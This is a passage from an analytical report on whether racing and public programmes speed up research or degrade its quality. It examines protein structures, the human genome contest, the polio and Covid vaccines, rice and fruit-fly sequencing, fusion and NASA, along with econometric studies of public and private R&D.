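The consortia were also faster, taking about seven months on average from data to deposit, compared with about twenty for the other laboratories. Much of this difference arose because the consortia worked on simpler proteins and did not have to write a paper. Still, it means that a team can be slower than its rivals in the race for an important result but faster over its work as a whole.

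Public funding alone doesn't explain the consortia's greater care. Many university laboratories also depend on public grants, but their scientists need to publish before their rivals to build a career, so Hill and Stein group them with industry.

#### Asking scientists directly

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined having early results for a project. They told some that a rival team was almost certainly doing similar work, and others that this was unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group's scores for the checks they would carry out were only 3.4% lower overall, but between 5% and 10% lower for repeating key experiments and running additional ones.

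This is the only part of the study that varied competition at random, so it is the best evidence that competition itself changes behaviour. The small drop in checks suggests that scientists would work faster mostly in other ways, perhaps by working longer hours or setting other projects aside. But respondents may not like to admit that they would skip checks. Answers were similar in most other fields of science, although fewer than one in ten of the researchers contacted completed the survey.

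#### How much do the losers lose?

Scientists may be rushing to avoid a loss that is smaller than they think. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied 1,611 races in which both teams had finished their work before either result became public. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones and were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They still received about 44% of each pair's combined citations, so these races were far from winner-take-all.

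The 822 scientists who answered a survey expected much worse. They put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%, and expected to lose 59% of their citations if that happened. Still, scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and those at the start of their careers received 34% fewer.

A funder could therefore make teams more careful without removing any of them, by increasing the rewards for finishing second or just by publishing how much teams actually lose when they do. Some journals now promise to treat a paper fairly if a rival has recently published the same finding. Structural biologists once had a stronger custom: if a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it to solve the structure alone. Teams could still compete to grow the crystals, which was the uncertain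 part of the work, without having to rush the careful work of solving the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce.

#### The cost of doing it again

Later teams closed about 75% of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing, measured by the best version of each structure eventually deposited. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Improving a structure was also expensive, because it usually requires a new crystal and new X-ray data. Using a figure of $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion.

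The lower figure is more believable because it includes only the repeat structures that fully made up the lost quality, about 19,000 of them. The higher one includes all 55,000 repeats, many of which improved nothing. Even the lower figure includes some improvements that would have come without racing, as equipment got better. It also omits the benefit to other scientists of being able to use the rough version in the meantime.

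### What the genome drafts lacked

Celera's challenge led the public genome project to publish a draft before the finished sequence, and the draft could contain a hundred times as many errors. Evan Eichler, a geneticist interviewed by Gitschier in *Stable in a Genome of Instability*, remembers a "culture shift" in 1998. Until then, the laboratories had worked slowly and methodically through their own regions.

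Celera lowered its standards too. Venter had predicted that reading each base ten times on average would leave fewer than 5,000 pieces and capture 99.99% of the part of the genome the teams were trying to sequence. Maynard Olson, the critic who had boycotted the Bermuda meeting, predicted more than 100,000 pieces, too many to place on the chromosomes and a poor basis for a finished sequence. Celera stopped after reading each base about five times, as its paper *The sequence of the human genome* (2001) reports, and added the public project's data to its own. Even with that help, its whole-genome method left 118,968 separate groups of pieces, much closer to Olson's forecast than to Venter's.

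#### The dispute over Celera's draft

In *On the sequencing of the human genome* (March 2002), Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, argued that Celera had not really tested its shotgun method. They said the company had cut the public project's assembled sequence into pieces of 550 bases, each overlapping the next by exactly half, and mixed them with its own data. Because evenly spaced pieces don't leave the gaps that random shotgun pieces do, a computer can join them up again and recover the original assembly.

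They showed this with the finished sequence of chromosome 22. When they reassembled evenly spaced pieces that covered the chromosome twice, half of the sequence lay in stretches of at least 421,000 bases. With the same number of random pieces, that figure fell to about 2,000 bases. Random pieces that covered the chromosome five times, about the same coverage as Celera's own data provided for the whole genome, gave only 11,000.

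In *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*, Maher reports that Celera's scientists replied that the simulations were flawed and rested on false assumptions. The genome scientist Philip Green sided with the public project and attacked the popular view that competition had been good for it. He wrote that competition "has the downside of encouraging shortcuts that may compromise the ultimate result".

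Celera gave a better answer two years later in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, by Istrail, Sutton and colleagues. The paper described a version of the genome that the company had assembled in December 2001 from its own data and a set of short public sequences that helped link distant pieces. It also compared both original drafts with the nearly finished public sequence of 2003.

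| Measure | Public draft, December 2000 | Celera draft, January 2001 | Celera's new version, December 2001 | Public sequence, October 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken pieces | 133,667 | 169,157 | 211,493 | 512 |
| Share of the 2003 sequence missing | 13% | 12% | 7% | – |
| Matching sequence in a consistent order | 73% | 79% | 96% | – |
| Linked pairs that suggest an assembly error | 5.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

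The last row uses pairs of short sequences that Celera read from the two ends of the same fragment. If an assembly puts the two ends too far apart or facing the wrong way, it probably contains a mistake. The test may favour Celera's versions, because it relied on Celera's data and most of the team had worked for the company. But the public sequence of 2003 did as well as Celera's best version, which suggests that any bias was small.

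George Church called the public and private drafts of the human genome "surprisingly similar" in the quality of their data and assembly, the Harvard Gazette reported. The two drafts covered similar amounts of the genome, but the public draft had many more pieces in the wrong order.

Both sides of the dispute were partly right. The public project's leaders were right that the 2001 paper did not prove that Celera's method worked alone. They had also said that the method might still work for a large genome, and the new version showed that it could produce a good draft. It had trouble with long duplicated stretches, which made up about half of what it missed. Less than a year after publishing its draft, Celera had a much better one, partly because its software was still improving.

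#### Was the quality lost or only postponed?

The public sequence's loss of quality was temporary. The number of pieces fell from 133,667 to 512 in less than three years. In 2004, the public project reported that its finished sequence had 341 remaining gaps and about one error in 100,000 bases, a tenth of the rate its own standard allowed. Researchers did not publish a complete human genome until 2022, because of technical limits rather than haste. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* explains that no machine can read a whole chromosome from end to end, and that the last gaps lay in the most repetitive DNA.

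Repairing the draft genome also wasted less work than repairing rushed protein structures. The public laboratories still had the clones they had used for the draft, so they could go back to them and close the gaps. Hill and Stein make the same distinction, saying that a rushed result does little harm if others can add to it, but a great deal if they have to start again.

The loss of quality was temporary only because funders had already agreed to pay for finishing the sequence, which Celera did not plan to do. If the public laboratories had left the human genome to the company in 1998, biologists might have had to work with a draft for much longer. Nobody has measured how many gene searches went wrong because a draft had pieces in the wrong place.

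### Polio vaccine in 1955

Mistakes in a vaccine can injure people before anyone can correct them. On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a trial involving about 1.8 million American schoolchildren. That same day, the government licensed five companies to sell it. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, had paid for the trial. Before the results were known, it had also promised $9 million for vaccine so that the companies could start production early.

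Salk's vaccine consisted of poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. One of the companies, Cutter Laboratories in California, failed to kill all the virus in about 120,000 doses. These doses caused around 40,000 mild cases of polio, paralysed about 200 people and killed 10. Many of the victims were unvaccinated and caught the virus from a vaccinated child. Cutter withdrew its vaccine on 27 April, 15 days after the licence, and the government suspended the whole programme on 7 May.

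The large trial could not have prevented this, because Cutter had not made the vaccine used in it. The trial's organisers had required manufacturers to produce several consecutive batches without live virus, and three laboratories had tested each batch. The government dropped the rule about consecutive batches when it licensed the vaccine, so companies could discard failed batches and submit the rest. Cutter had found live virus in about a third of its batches. Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government's testing laboratory, had seen samples of the company's vaccine paralyse monkeys.

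The Cutter incident is weak evidence about rivalry. Nobody held a patent on the vaccine, and the companies were sharing a market more than competing to be first. Most of the pressure came from frightened parents and the approach of summer, when polio spread fastest. Delay would also have led to deaths, since about 29,000 Americans caught polio that year. But a few weeks spent checking each company's record of failed batches would probably have revealed the problem. The charity's early order saved time without adding to the danger, unlike the government's decision to drop a check.

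### Covid-19 vaccines in 2020

The American government used advance orders on a much larger scale in Operation Warp Speed, which it announced on 15 May 2020. It aimed to have 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021. Companies normally wait for the results of a large trial before they pay for mass production, because most of the money is wasted if the vaccine fails. The government took over much of that risk so that companies could produce doses while the trials were still running.

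Moderna received about $955 million from the US government for development and $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no US government money for development, but had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. The government also backed several other companies. It did not run a rival vaccine team, so this was not the usual kind of race between public and private teams. Its orders made finishing second more valuable, because a company could expect to sell its vaccine even if another finished first.

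The large trials went ahead in full. Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000, with half of each group receiving a placebo.

| Trial | Covid-19 cases with the vaccine | Cases with the placebo | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 8 | 162 | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | 11 | 185 | 18 December 2020 |

There was political pressure to go faster. In September the heads of nine competing companies publicly promised not to seek approval before they had results from large trials. In October the Food and Drug Administration asked for at least two months of follow-up on half of the participants, which ruled out an authorisation before the presidential election in November. However, the agency accepted less follow-up than it would for a normal licence, which Pfizer's vaccine did not get until August 2021.

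Funding did not prevent every delay. By the end of January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released about 64 million vaccine doses, roughly a fifth of the original target.

Haste did cause serious manufacturing mistakes. Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor that the government had paid to reserve factory space, made vaccines for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at a plant in Baltimore. In early 2021, ingredients from one vaccine contaminated a batch of the other, enough for up to 15 million doses. This is the closest parallel to Cutter, where a hurried manufacturer also made a bad batch. This time, Johnson & Johnson found the problem in a quality test, and none of the batch reached the public.

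Haste can also harm trials. Some participants in AstraZeneca's British trial accidentally received half a dose in their first injection, which made the results hard to interpret. Hill and Stein think extreme time pressure probably caused the mistake, and point out that correcting such a study requires enrolling new people. A separate American trial with about 32,000 participants, which Operation Warp Speed helped fund, later produced clearer results.

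Even a careful vaccine trial of ordinary size is too small to detect very rare harms. In April 2021, American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six reports of an unusual kind of blood clot among nearly 7 million recipients. They found the risk because they kept monitoring the vaccine after it was in use, and they could still halt vaccinations.

### When speed didn't require cutting corners

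Public money sped up development safely when it paid for several steps to be done at once. Making a vaccine before its trial ends risks money, but harms no one if the doses are thrown away. This worked in 2020 because someone other than the competing companies decided whether a vaccine was good enough, and because spending early did not commit anyone to using the result. The charity's money had sped up development in the same way in 1955, but the government then failed to check what the manufacturers had made.

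Extra money may not make scientists more careful in fields like structural biology, where they decide for themselves when their work is good enough. A grant that lets more teams compete over the same protein could even make them less careful. The consortia did better work on important proteins because their staff had less reason to worry about losing the race.

The protein studies are probably better evidence of how racing affects effort than of how much danger it creates. A poor structure rarely injures anyone, so scientists may take risks in protein work that they would not take with a vaccine. On the other hand, anyone can look up a structure's quality scores, which should discourage careless work, and many dangerous technologies have no such public record.

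Whether the damage can be repaired matters even more. Biologists could live with a flawed genome for three years because its flaws did not spread or grow. Cutter's vaccine was off the market in 15 days, but by then the virus was already spreading to unvaccinated people. In the formal models of AI races, the disaster is irreversible, so the repaired genome is a poor guide to that danger.

Operation Warp Speed is a better guide, but its method worked because researchers knew how to test whether a vaccine was effective and could do so on tens of thousands of volunteers before offering it to everyone else. If nobody knows how to test a technology for its worst dangers, or if the test itself could cause the disaster, a government can still pay for early production, but it can't rely on a trial to decide whether to release the product.

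## Five other public programmes beside private ones

Governments have tried arrangements with private firms other than the human genome contest and Operation Warp Speed's advance orders. Public laboratories divided the work of sequencing the fruit-fly genome with a company, and they used data that companies had paid for to sequence the rice genome. Japan announced a national computer project, and other countries rushed to match it. Fusion start-ups have multiplied while an international reactor project has moved slowly. NASA has built its own rocket while buying flights on private ones.

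The five cases chosen here can show how an effect came about, but not how often to expect one, because nobody keeps a list of the public projects that private firms ignored.

### The fruit fly: a company that wanted a demonstration

Gerald Rubin's group at the University of California, Berkeley, was already sequencing the fruit fly genome with federal money when Celera appeared in 1998. There was no private race for the fly before then. Celera wanted to try its whole-genome shotgun method on a smaller genome before turning to the human one. The public project's managers soon took this into account in the five-year plan that Goodman described, which set a target for the fly of 2002, "or earlier because of anticipated work in the private sector".

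Rubin and Venter announced a partnership in January 1999. The *Memorandum of Understanding* between Celera Genomics and the Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project set out the terms. Celera would read random pieces of the genome until it had covered each base about ten times. The Berkeley group would read both ends of 12,500 longer fragments and map them, which would help Celera's computers put the pieces in order. Then the public laboratories would close the gaps. Each side paid its own costs, and either could leave with thirty days' notice.

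Celera's data were open because Berkeley's federal grant let it use other people's sequence only if that sequence was already public. Celera therefore had to put its data in GenBank if it wanted Berkeley to finish the sequence. This gave the public side leverage over Celera that it lacked in the race to sequence the human genome.

Officials forecast in the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project and Celera Shake Hands Over Plans to Sequence* (1999) that the partnership could save $10 million of public money and two years. The partners published their sequence in March 2000, about two years ahead of the target. It covered about 120 million of the fly's 165 million bases, including the great majority of its genes, and had roughly 1,600 gaps, according to the institute's *Science Papers on the Genome Sequence of Fruitfly (Drosophila Melanogaster)* (2000).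 The public laboratories expected to spend another year on the gaps.

Two years is a generous estimate of the time Celera saved, because the 2002 target was for a complete sequence and faster machines would have helped Berkeley even without Celera. But the Berkeley group had finished only about 20% of the genome by May 1999, so Celera very probably brought the usable version forward by a year or more.

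Celera could be generous because the fly genome was not its product. In *All for All*, Sulston (2006) calls the fly sequence a "very public advertisement" for the human one. The deal also gave the company an ally in Rubin, who spoke in its support at congressional hearings on the public project's budget. Even so, Celera broke the agreement by first posting the fly data with copyright restrictions, which the Cambridge geneticist Michael Ashburner got removed. Although Sulston is not a neutral witness, his explanation fits what happened next. Francis Collins had hoped the partnership would be a pilot for a similar one on the human genome, but attempts to arrange one had failed by the end of 1999.

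### Rice: public laboratories that finished what companies started

The rice genome is about an eighth as long as the human one. Rice is closely related to wheat and maize, so a map of its genes is useful to anyone who breeds cereals. Scientists from ten countries agreed in September 1997 to sequence it together. By early 2000, the participating countries had spent more than $200 million and mapped about 10% of the genome, according to a summary of a *Science* editorial published by IATP (2000), an American policy institute. The project was originally due to finish in 2008 (*Rice genes offer grains of hope for hungry*, The Christian Science Monitor).

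Two companies overtook the public rice genome project. In April 2000, the University of Washington (2000) announced that its researchers had made a working draft of the genome with money from Monsanto, the American seed company. The draft covered about 85% of the genome. Monsanto gave its files to the public project and let other researchers see the data if they registered. Anyone who wanted to patent an invention based directly on the data had to give Monsanto an early chance to negotiate a licence.

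Syngenta, a Swiss company that sells seeds and farm chemicals, was less open. It had finished its draft by January 2001 but did not publish it until April 2002. Connor (2002), in *Firm defends deal to keep rice DNA secret*, put the cost at about $30 million. *Science* let the company keep the sequence on its own website, as it had let Celera do the year before. Academics could use the data freely, but companies needed a licence. Twenty geneticists complained to the journal, and later that year Syngenta agreed to pass its data to the public project, which would put the combined sequence in public databases, as Normile (2002) reported.

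Competition may also have pushed Syngenta to publish, because a draft sequence loses much of its value as a secret once someone else has published a similar one. The Beijing Genomics Institute had sequenced another subspecies of rice in less than two years and released the data freely. Frontline, an Indian magazine, suggested that this progress led Syngenta to release its own sequence.

#### How much time did the companies save?

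The public laboratories could use Monsanto's data directly because they and Monsanto had both sequenced rice in large cloned fragments. If Monsanto had read a fragment five times, the Japanese team needed only to add enough readings to reach ten. *Meeting Highlights*, a 2002 conference report, noted that this change of plan would produce a draft much sooner than the team had hoped. It also recorded that an American group had raised its genome map's coverage from about 80% to 90% by adding Monsanto's data.

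The public project released its draft in December 2002. CSREES, an agency of the US Department of Agriculture, described this as six years ahead of schedule in *U.S. Rice Genome Sequencing Project*. That exaggerates the gain, because it compares the date of a draft with a deadline for the finished sequence. The finished sequence came out in August 2005, about three years early.

Members of the project credited the companies with part of this. *International Research Team Announces Finished Rice Genome* (2005), from The Institute for Genomic Research, one of the laboratories, says the donated data saved the consortium time and money. But sequencing was also getting cheaper every year, the United States had funded two new teams in 1999, and some of the American laboratories had experience from the human genome. The companies' data could account for anything from a few months of the three years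 to most of them.

Comparing Syngenta's $30 million with the public project's $200 million is not a fair test of efficiency, because the public money paid for work in ten countries towards a much more accurate sequence. Syngenta's scientists thought their draft covered about 99% of the genome, but a later assembly of the company's data matched only 78% of the finished public sequence. The International Rice Genome Sequencing Project's *The world's no. 1 food crop is now completely sequenced* describes the earlier drafts as too incomplete and inaccurate for identifying important genes. The public team had an interest in saying so, but the difference in coverage is large.

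### Japan's Fifth Generation: a project that other countries copied

In 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced that it would develop a "fifth generation" of computers. These machines would use many processors at once and draw logical conclusions from stored facts instead of running a fixed list of instructions. The project began in 1982 and lasted about ten years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put its budget at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers.

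Companies already sold computers and early AI software, but none was racing to build this kind of machine. The project was civilian, open to foreign researchers and not meant to produce anything for sale, but many American computer experts called it a threat to their country's lead in computing. *Project START* describes three programmes that soon began in response: the American corporate research consortium MCC, Europe's ESPRIT and Britain's Alvey. In 1983 the United States also began its Strategic Computing Initiative under DARPA, the military research agency. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) describes the result as a global arms race that lasted more than a decade.

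The American and British responses cost more than the Japanese programme. Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* puts American spending on Strategic Computing at about $100 million a year for ten years, which is more than twice the Japanese budget. Britain planned to spend £350 million on Alvey over five years, with industry paying part of the cost. The change in private spending is harder to estimate. MCC's members pooled money for joint research, and some of that research may have replaced work they would have paid for themselves.

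These programmes probably had other causes besides Japan's announcement. Japanese companies had recently caught up with American ones in memory chips, and many Western observers credited joint research that the same ministry had organised. A new Japanese project therefore looked dangerous despite its modest budget. DARPA officials had also wanted a larger computing programme before Japan's announcement, and American military spending was rising quickly. The announcement made it easier for them to get the money.

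None of the programmes produced the intelligent machines their supporters had promised. The Japanese team built working parallel computers, but ordinary microprocessors improved so fast that specialised hardware soon lost its advantage. Levin and Maas think DARPA misjudged how close the field was to its goal. Because the programmes did not produce the promised machines, there is no completion date that the race could have brought forward.

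The programmes did change how governments paid for research. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered this the main effect outside Japan. He recalled that European companies and universities had previously had very little contact, even within one country. Programmes such as Alvey and ESPRIT required them to work together. That may have helped computing in the long run, although nobody has estimated when or by how much.

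### Fusion: start-ups beside a slow reactor

Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. In 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to build ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France. ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold extremely hot fuel away from its walls. The partners originally hoped to switch it on in 2016, but under the schedule its managers presented in 2024, research would start in 2034 and experiments with the fuel intended for power plants in 2039.

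Levin and Maas put ITER's construction cost at just under $2 billion a year for twelve years. No exact total exists, because the partners supply most of the parts themselves and don't all report their costs. Fusion for Energy, the agency that manages the European contribution, reports in *Investment in fusion private sector initiatives reaches 13 billion EUR* that the European Union has spent €6.8 billion on its 45% share.

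A few small fusion companies existed when the partners signed the agreement, but private money was scarce for years afterwards. By September 2025, investors had put about €13 billion into 77 companies, nearly a quarter of it since June, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025). The total was more than eight times the 2020 level. Companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, the most in the six years of the industry's annual survey, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026).

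ITER's delays probably helped make room for the start-ups, but they were not enough by themselves. ITER was already years late by 2016, when its partners moved the starting date to 2025, yet most of the private money came after 2020. Several other things also changed. New superconductors allowed engineers to make stronger magnets, so a tokamak could be much smaller. In December 2022, a US government laboratory used lasers to get more energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers had delivered to it. More recently, data centres have made electricity more valuable.

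ITER also helped its private rivals. Most private fusion money goes to magnetic designs, mainly tokamaks, so the companies can build on decades of public research into the same kind of machine. Suppliers learned how to make the parts by filling ITER's orders. The project may also have pushed scientists into the private sector by taking money from smaller public laboratories. The US government stopped funding the tokamak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2016, after years of pressure on the fusion budget, partly from ITER. Two years later, researchers from MIT founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has since raised more money than any other fusion company.

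Europe pays 45% of ITER's construction costs and the United States about 9%, yet American companies have received 53% of private fusion investment worldwide. This gap is weak evidence that ITER held European start-ups back, perhaps by keeping European engineers and firms busy with its contracts. The evidence is weak because American technology companies raise more money than European ones in many fields.

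Nobody can yet say whether the competition has brought fusion power forward. Commonwealth Fusion said in 2026 that its SPARC reactor was about 75% complete, and no start-up had reached breakeven (getting as much energy out of the fuel as goes into heating it), according to The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (2026). Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that about 70% of the companies in the 2026 industry survey expected a fusion plant to sell electricity by the 2030s. If they are right, some of them will overtake ITER, but such dates can easily slip, as ITER's have.

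### Space launch: building one rocket and buying flights on others

NASA has bought services from private rocket companies and also built its own rocket. In 2006, it began paying companies to develop ways to deliver cargo to the International Space Station. It paid a fixed amount each time a company passed a milestone. The companies had to add their own money, and they kept ownership of their designs. NASA spent about $800 million on this programme, including $396 million for SpaceX, which put in somewhat more than that itself.

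Boeing and Lockheed Martin already made large rockets, mainly for the military, but few companies were competing to offer cheap flights. NASA's orders probably kept SpaceX in business. The company had lost its first three rockets and was almost out of money in 2008, when NASA signed a $1.6 billion contract for twelve deliveries to the International Space Station. The Falcon 9 first flew in 2010, and SpaceX's first cargo reached the station in 2012.

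The arrangement was also cheap for NASA. In 2011, the agency estimated that developing the Falcon 9 would have cost nearly $4 billion by its traditional methods, or $1.7 billion by a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent about $300 million, less than a fifth of the lower estimate. The estimates came from a cost model based on earlier projects, so the exact ratio is unreliable. SpaceX also benefited from NASA's research, including a heat-shield material that it adapted for its capsule.

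Congress took the opposite approach to flights beyond Earth orbit. In 2010, it ordered NASA to build a very large rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and wanted it ready by the end of 2016. The SLS first flew in November 2022, by which time it had cost $23.8 billion, according to NASA's inspector general. The inspector general also estimated that each of the first four missions would cost $4.1 billion for the rocket, its crew capsule and ground operations. In April 2026, the SLS carried four astronauts around the Moon.

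NASA's SLS rocket did not stop private companies from building large rockets. SpaceX announced the Falcon Heavy in 2011, a few months after Congress ordered the SLS, and flew it in 2018 after paying for development itself. The SLS did take some business away from private rockets for a time. Congress required NASA to use the SLS for Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons, then relaxed the rule when the rocket was late and expensive. NASA bought a Falcon Heavy launch for $178 million instead, and the probe left in October 2024.

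NASA's orders only partly explain private growth. SpaceX also had a wealthy founder, military contracts and commercial satellites to launch, and later a satellite internet business. By 2024, it was launching more than 130 rockets a year, mostly for that business. NASA's money seems to have mattered most around 2008, when the company had few other customers.

Buying from two companies also made it easier for NASA to be careful. In 2014, it ordered crew capsules from Boeing and SpaceX. Boeing's capsule had thruster trouble on its first flight with astronauts in 2024, so NASA brought it back empty and flew the crew home in a SpaceX capsule. If Boeing had been the only supplier, NASA would have had a stronger reason to risk bringing the crew back in Boeing's capsule.

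### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Private rivals at the start | Public money | Effect on dates or private spending | Were results shared? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | None; Celera entered in 1998 | Forecast saving of $10 million | Usable sequence up to two years early | Yes, after a dispute over copyright | Faster sequencing machines |
| Rice | No announced rival in 1997 | Over $200 million by early 2000 | Finished sequence about three years early | Public data freely; company data with conditions at first | Cheaper sequencing, more public teams |
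| Fifth Generation | No race for the same machine | About $417 million | Larger programmes abroad; no clear effect on dates | Largely | Japan's success in chips, US military plans |
| Fusion | A few small companies | €6.8 billion from the EU alone | Private funding up more than eightfold since 2020; no power plant yet | Among ITER's partners; less so by companies | Better magnets, demand for electricity |
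| Space launch | Established rocket makers and a few start-ups | About $800 million for cargo development; $23.8 billion for the SLS by 2022 | More private investment; cargo flights from 2012 | NASA's research, but not the companies' designs | Military and satellite customers, wealthy founders |

In the fly, rice and fusion cases, most of the private money came after the public project had begun, so they are better evidence of how companies respond to an existing public project than of what happens when a government joins a private race. NASA's cargo programme is closer to the second situation, but there the government was a buyer and did not compete itself.

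Slow public projects seem to leave room for companies, but probably attract them only when somebody has a credible way to finish sooner. Celera, Monsanto and Syngenta all entered fields where the official finishing date was years away, and fusion start-ups now promise power plants before ITER is due to run at full strength. Most had a new method that made a faster attempt possible. Celera and Syngenta used whole-genome shotgun sequencing, and fusion start-ups could use stronger magnets. Monsanto's researchers sequenced cloned fragments, as the public laboratories did, but made only a working draft, which takes much less work than a finished sequence.

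Whether a national programme provokes foreign ones seems to depend on who can join and how threatening the sponsor already looks. Japan's project provoked larger programmes within two years, although it was open and had a small budget. ITER avoided this kind of public race by making the main powers partners, but it did not end national competition in fusion, since China now has the second-largest private fusion investment, after the United States. China also belonged to the public rice project while the Beijing Genomics Institute sequenced a different subspecies. Governments are evidently willing to join a shared project while backing their own teams.

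Companies shared most readily when the results were not what they sold. Celera gave away the fly genome but not the human one. Monsanto and Syngenta made their money from seeds and chemicals, so they could benefit from research that others did with free data, as Merck could with its gene fragments. SpaceX sells launches and has kept its rocket designs to itself. A public team can improve its chances of getting a company to share by offering something the company needs, as Berkeley did when it offered to finish the fly sequence if the data were made public.

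Extra money and teams most clearly sped up projects that researchers could divide into well-understood parts. Levin and Maas call this a problem's "surface area". Sequencing a genome has a large surface area because laboratories can each take a chromosome and know when they have finished. Nobody in the Fifth Generation project or its foreign rivals yet knew how to divide up the work of building an intelligent machine, so the extra programmes mostly added more attempts at the same unsolved problem.

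## Statistical studies of public research money and private research

Public and private money both go to promising fields, which can hide crowding out. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, found that American companies patent slightly more when universities patent more in the same fields. But when they counted only the changes in university patenting that came from congressional politics, they found that companies patented less as universities patented more.

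Economists avoid this problem by looking for changes in public funding that are unrelated to how promising a field is. Such changes can come from wars, seats on congressional committees, or luck in a grant competition. Each source affects only some kinds of public research, which partly explains why the studies reach different conclusions.

### Grants and contracts

Defence research budgets depend more on wars and politics than on which industries have the best ideas. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, used changes in these budgets to study industries across the rich countries of the OECD and individual firms in France. A 10% increase in government research funding led companies to spend 5% to 6% more on their own research. It also raised private research in the same industry abroad, and the extra private research made companies more productive.

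The dollar size of this effect depends on how much the government and companies were already spending. If a government spends $1 billion on research in an industry and companies spend $5 billion, an extra $100 million of public money brings in $250 million to $300 million of private money. If the companies spend only $1 billion, the same $100 million brings in $50 million to $60 million. Some of this extra private spending may come from companies preparing for future defence orders, which a public laboratory wouldn't place.

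Medical grants provide a different test, because the NIH scores applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are hardly better than those just below it. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) grouped applications by disease, scientific topic and year. Using patents from 1980 to 2012, they compared groups in which an unusually large share of these borderline applications had won funding with groups in which fewer had.

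Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant for. The study counted every company patent related to the research area, including those that didn't cite NIH work, so the estimate is net of any patents lost because public money led companies to drop projects.

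This is good evidence that public medical research helps companies, but most NIH money pays for basic research. A drug company usually needs years of work to turn that research into a product, so it is rarely racing NIH scientists to the same result. The lucky groups also received fairly small increases within an established system, which is very different from a government starting a large new project.

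*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used a similar method to study small energy companies that applied for grants from the US Department of Energy. Companies that narrowly won a first grant of about $150,000 were roughly twice as likely to raise venture capital later as those that narrowly missed one (19% against 10%). Second-stage grants of about $1 million had no such effect. The first grant helped because it paid for a prototype, which showed investors whether the technology worked. Investors don't seem to have treated the grant itself as a mark of approval. A government can therefore add competitors to a race quite cheaply, at least where a prototype costs little.

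Energy grants also benefit inventors well beyond the companies that receive them. Some American states automatically top up federal grants, and Myers and Lanahan used this extra money to measure how much other inventors gained. For every patent by a company with a grant, companies and inventors without one produced three additional patents, as Arora and colleagues report.

#### The space race

The American space programme of the 1960s is the closest of these cases to a single large public project with a deadline. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, studied its effect on manufacturing from 1947 to 1992. According to the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), they used declassified CIA documents to identify which industries in which American counties specialised in technology useful for space before the race began. These places received a windfall because of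 rivalry with the Soviet Union, regardless of their economic prospects.

Kantor and Whalley found that research by NASA's contractors increased output, employment and investment in space-related industries. The effect on the wider economy was modest, and the gains went mainly to certain industries and regions (Florida State University, 2026). This makes it harder to argue that a large public project will speed up private research in fields far from its own goal. The result doesn't count against the programme's success in reaching the Moon, because the study measured economic growth.

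### Inventions that compete with companies' own

Arora and colleagues come closest to studying a public rival because they separate public research that companies can use from public inventions they may have to compete against. They followed 3,372 American companies listed on the stock market from 1986 to 2015. For each company, they measured three university outputs: papers in the fields where the company published, patents in the areas where it patented, and PhD graduates whose dissertations resembled its patents.

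Arora and colleagues predicted each federal agency's research budget from the make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set it. These budgets tend to be larger when the subcommittee has more Democrats or a narrower majority. They then traced the money to the fields it supported and the companies working in them. This method could still give wrong results if the same political changes affected companies in other ways, such as through regulation.

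The table shows how a 10% increase in university patents or PhD graduates in a company's areas of work affects the company, as calculated from the study's estimates.

| Outcome for the company | 10% more university patents | 10% more PhD graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 2.4% fewer | 3.3% more |
| Scientific papers | 1.5% fewer | 1.3% more |
| Research spending | 1.9% less | 2.2% more |
| Prominent scientists employed | 0.3% fewer | 0.4% more |

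The fall in research spending is not quite statistically significant. University papers had almost no effect on most of these outcomes, which is surprising, since economists often justify public research by the free knowledge it provides.

Arora and colleagues report much larger effects, including a 51% fall in company patents when university patents rise by one standard deviation. But exposure to university patents varies so much between companies that a rise of one standard deviation would nearly triple the average company's exposure. The 51% figure also assumes that every additional university patent reduces company patents by as much as the first. If the percentage relationship in the table instead holds across the whole increase, company patents would fall by about 24%.

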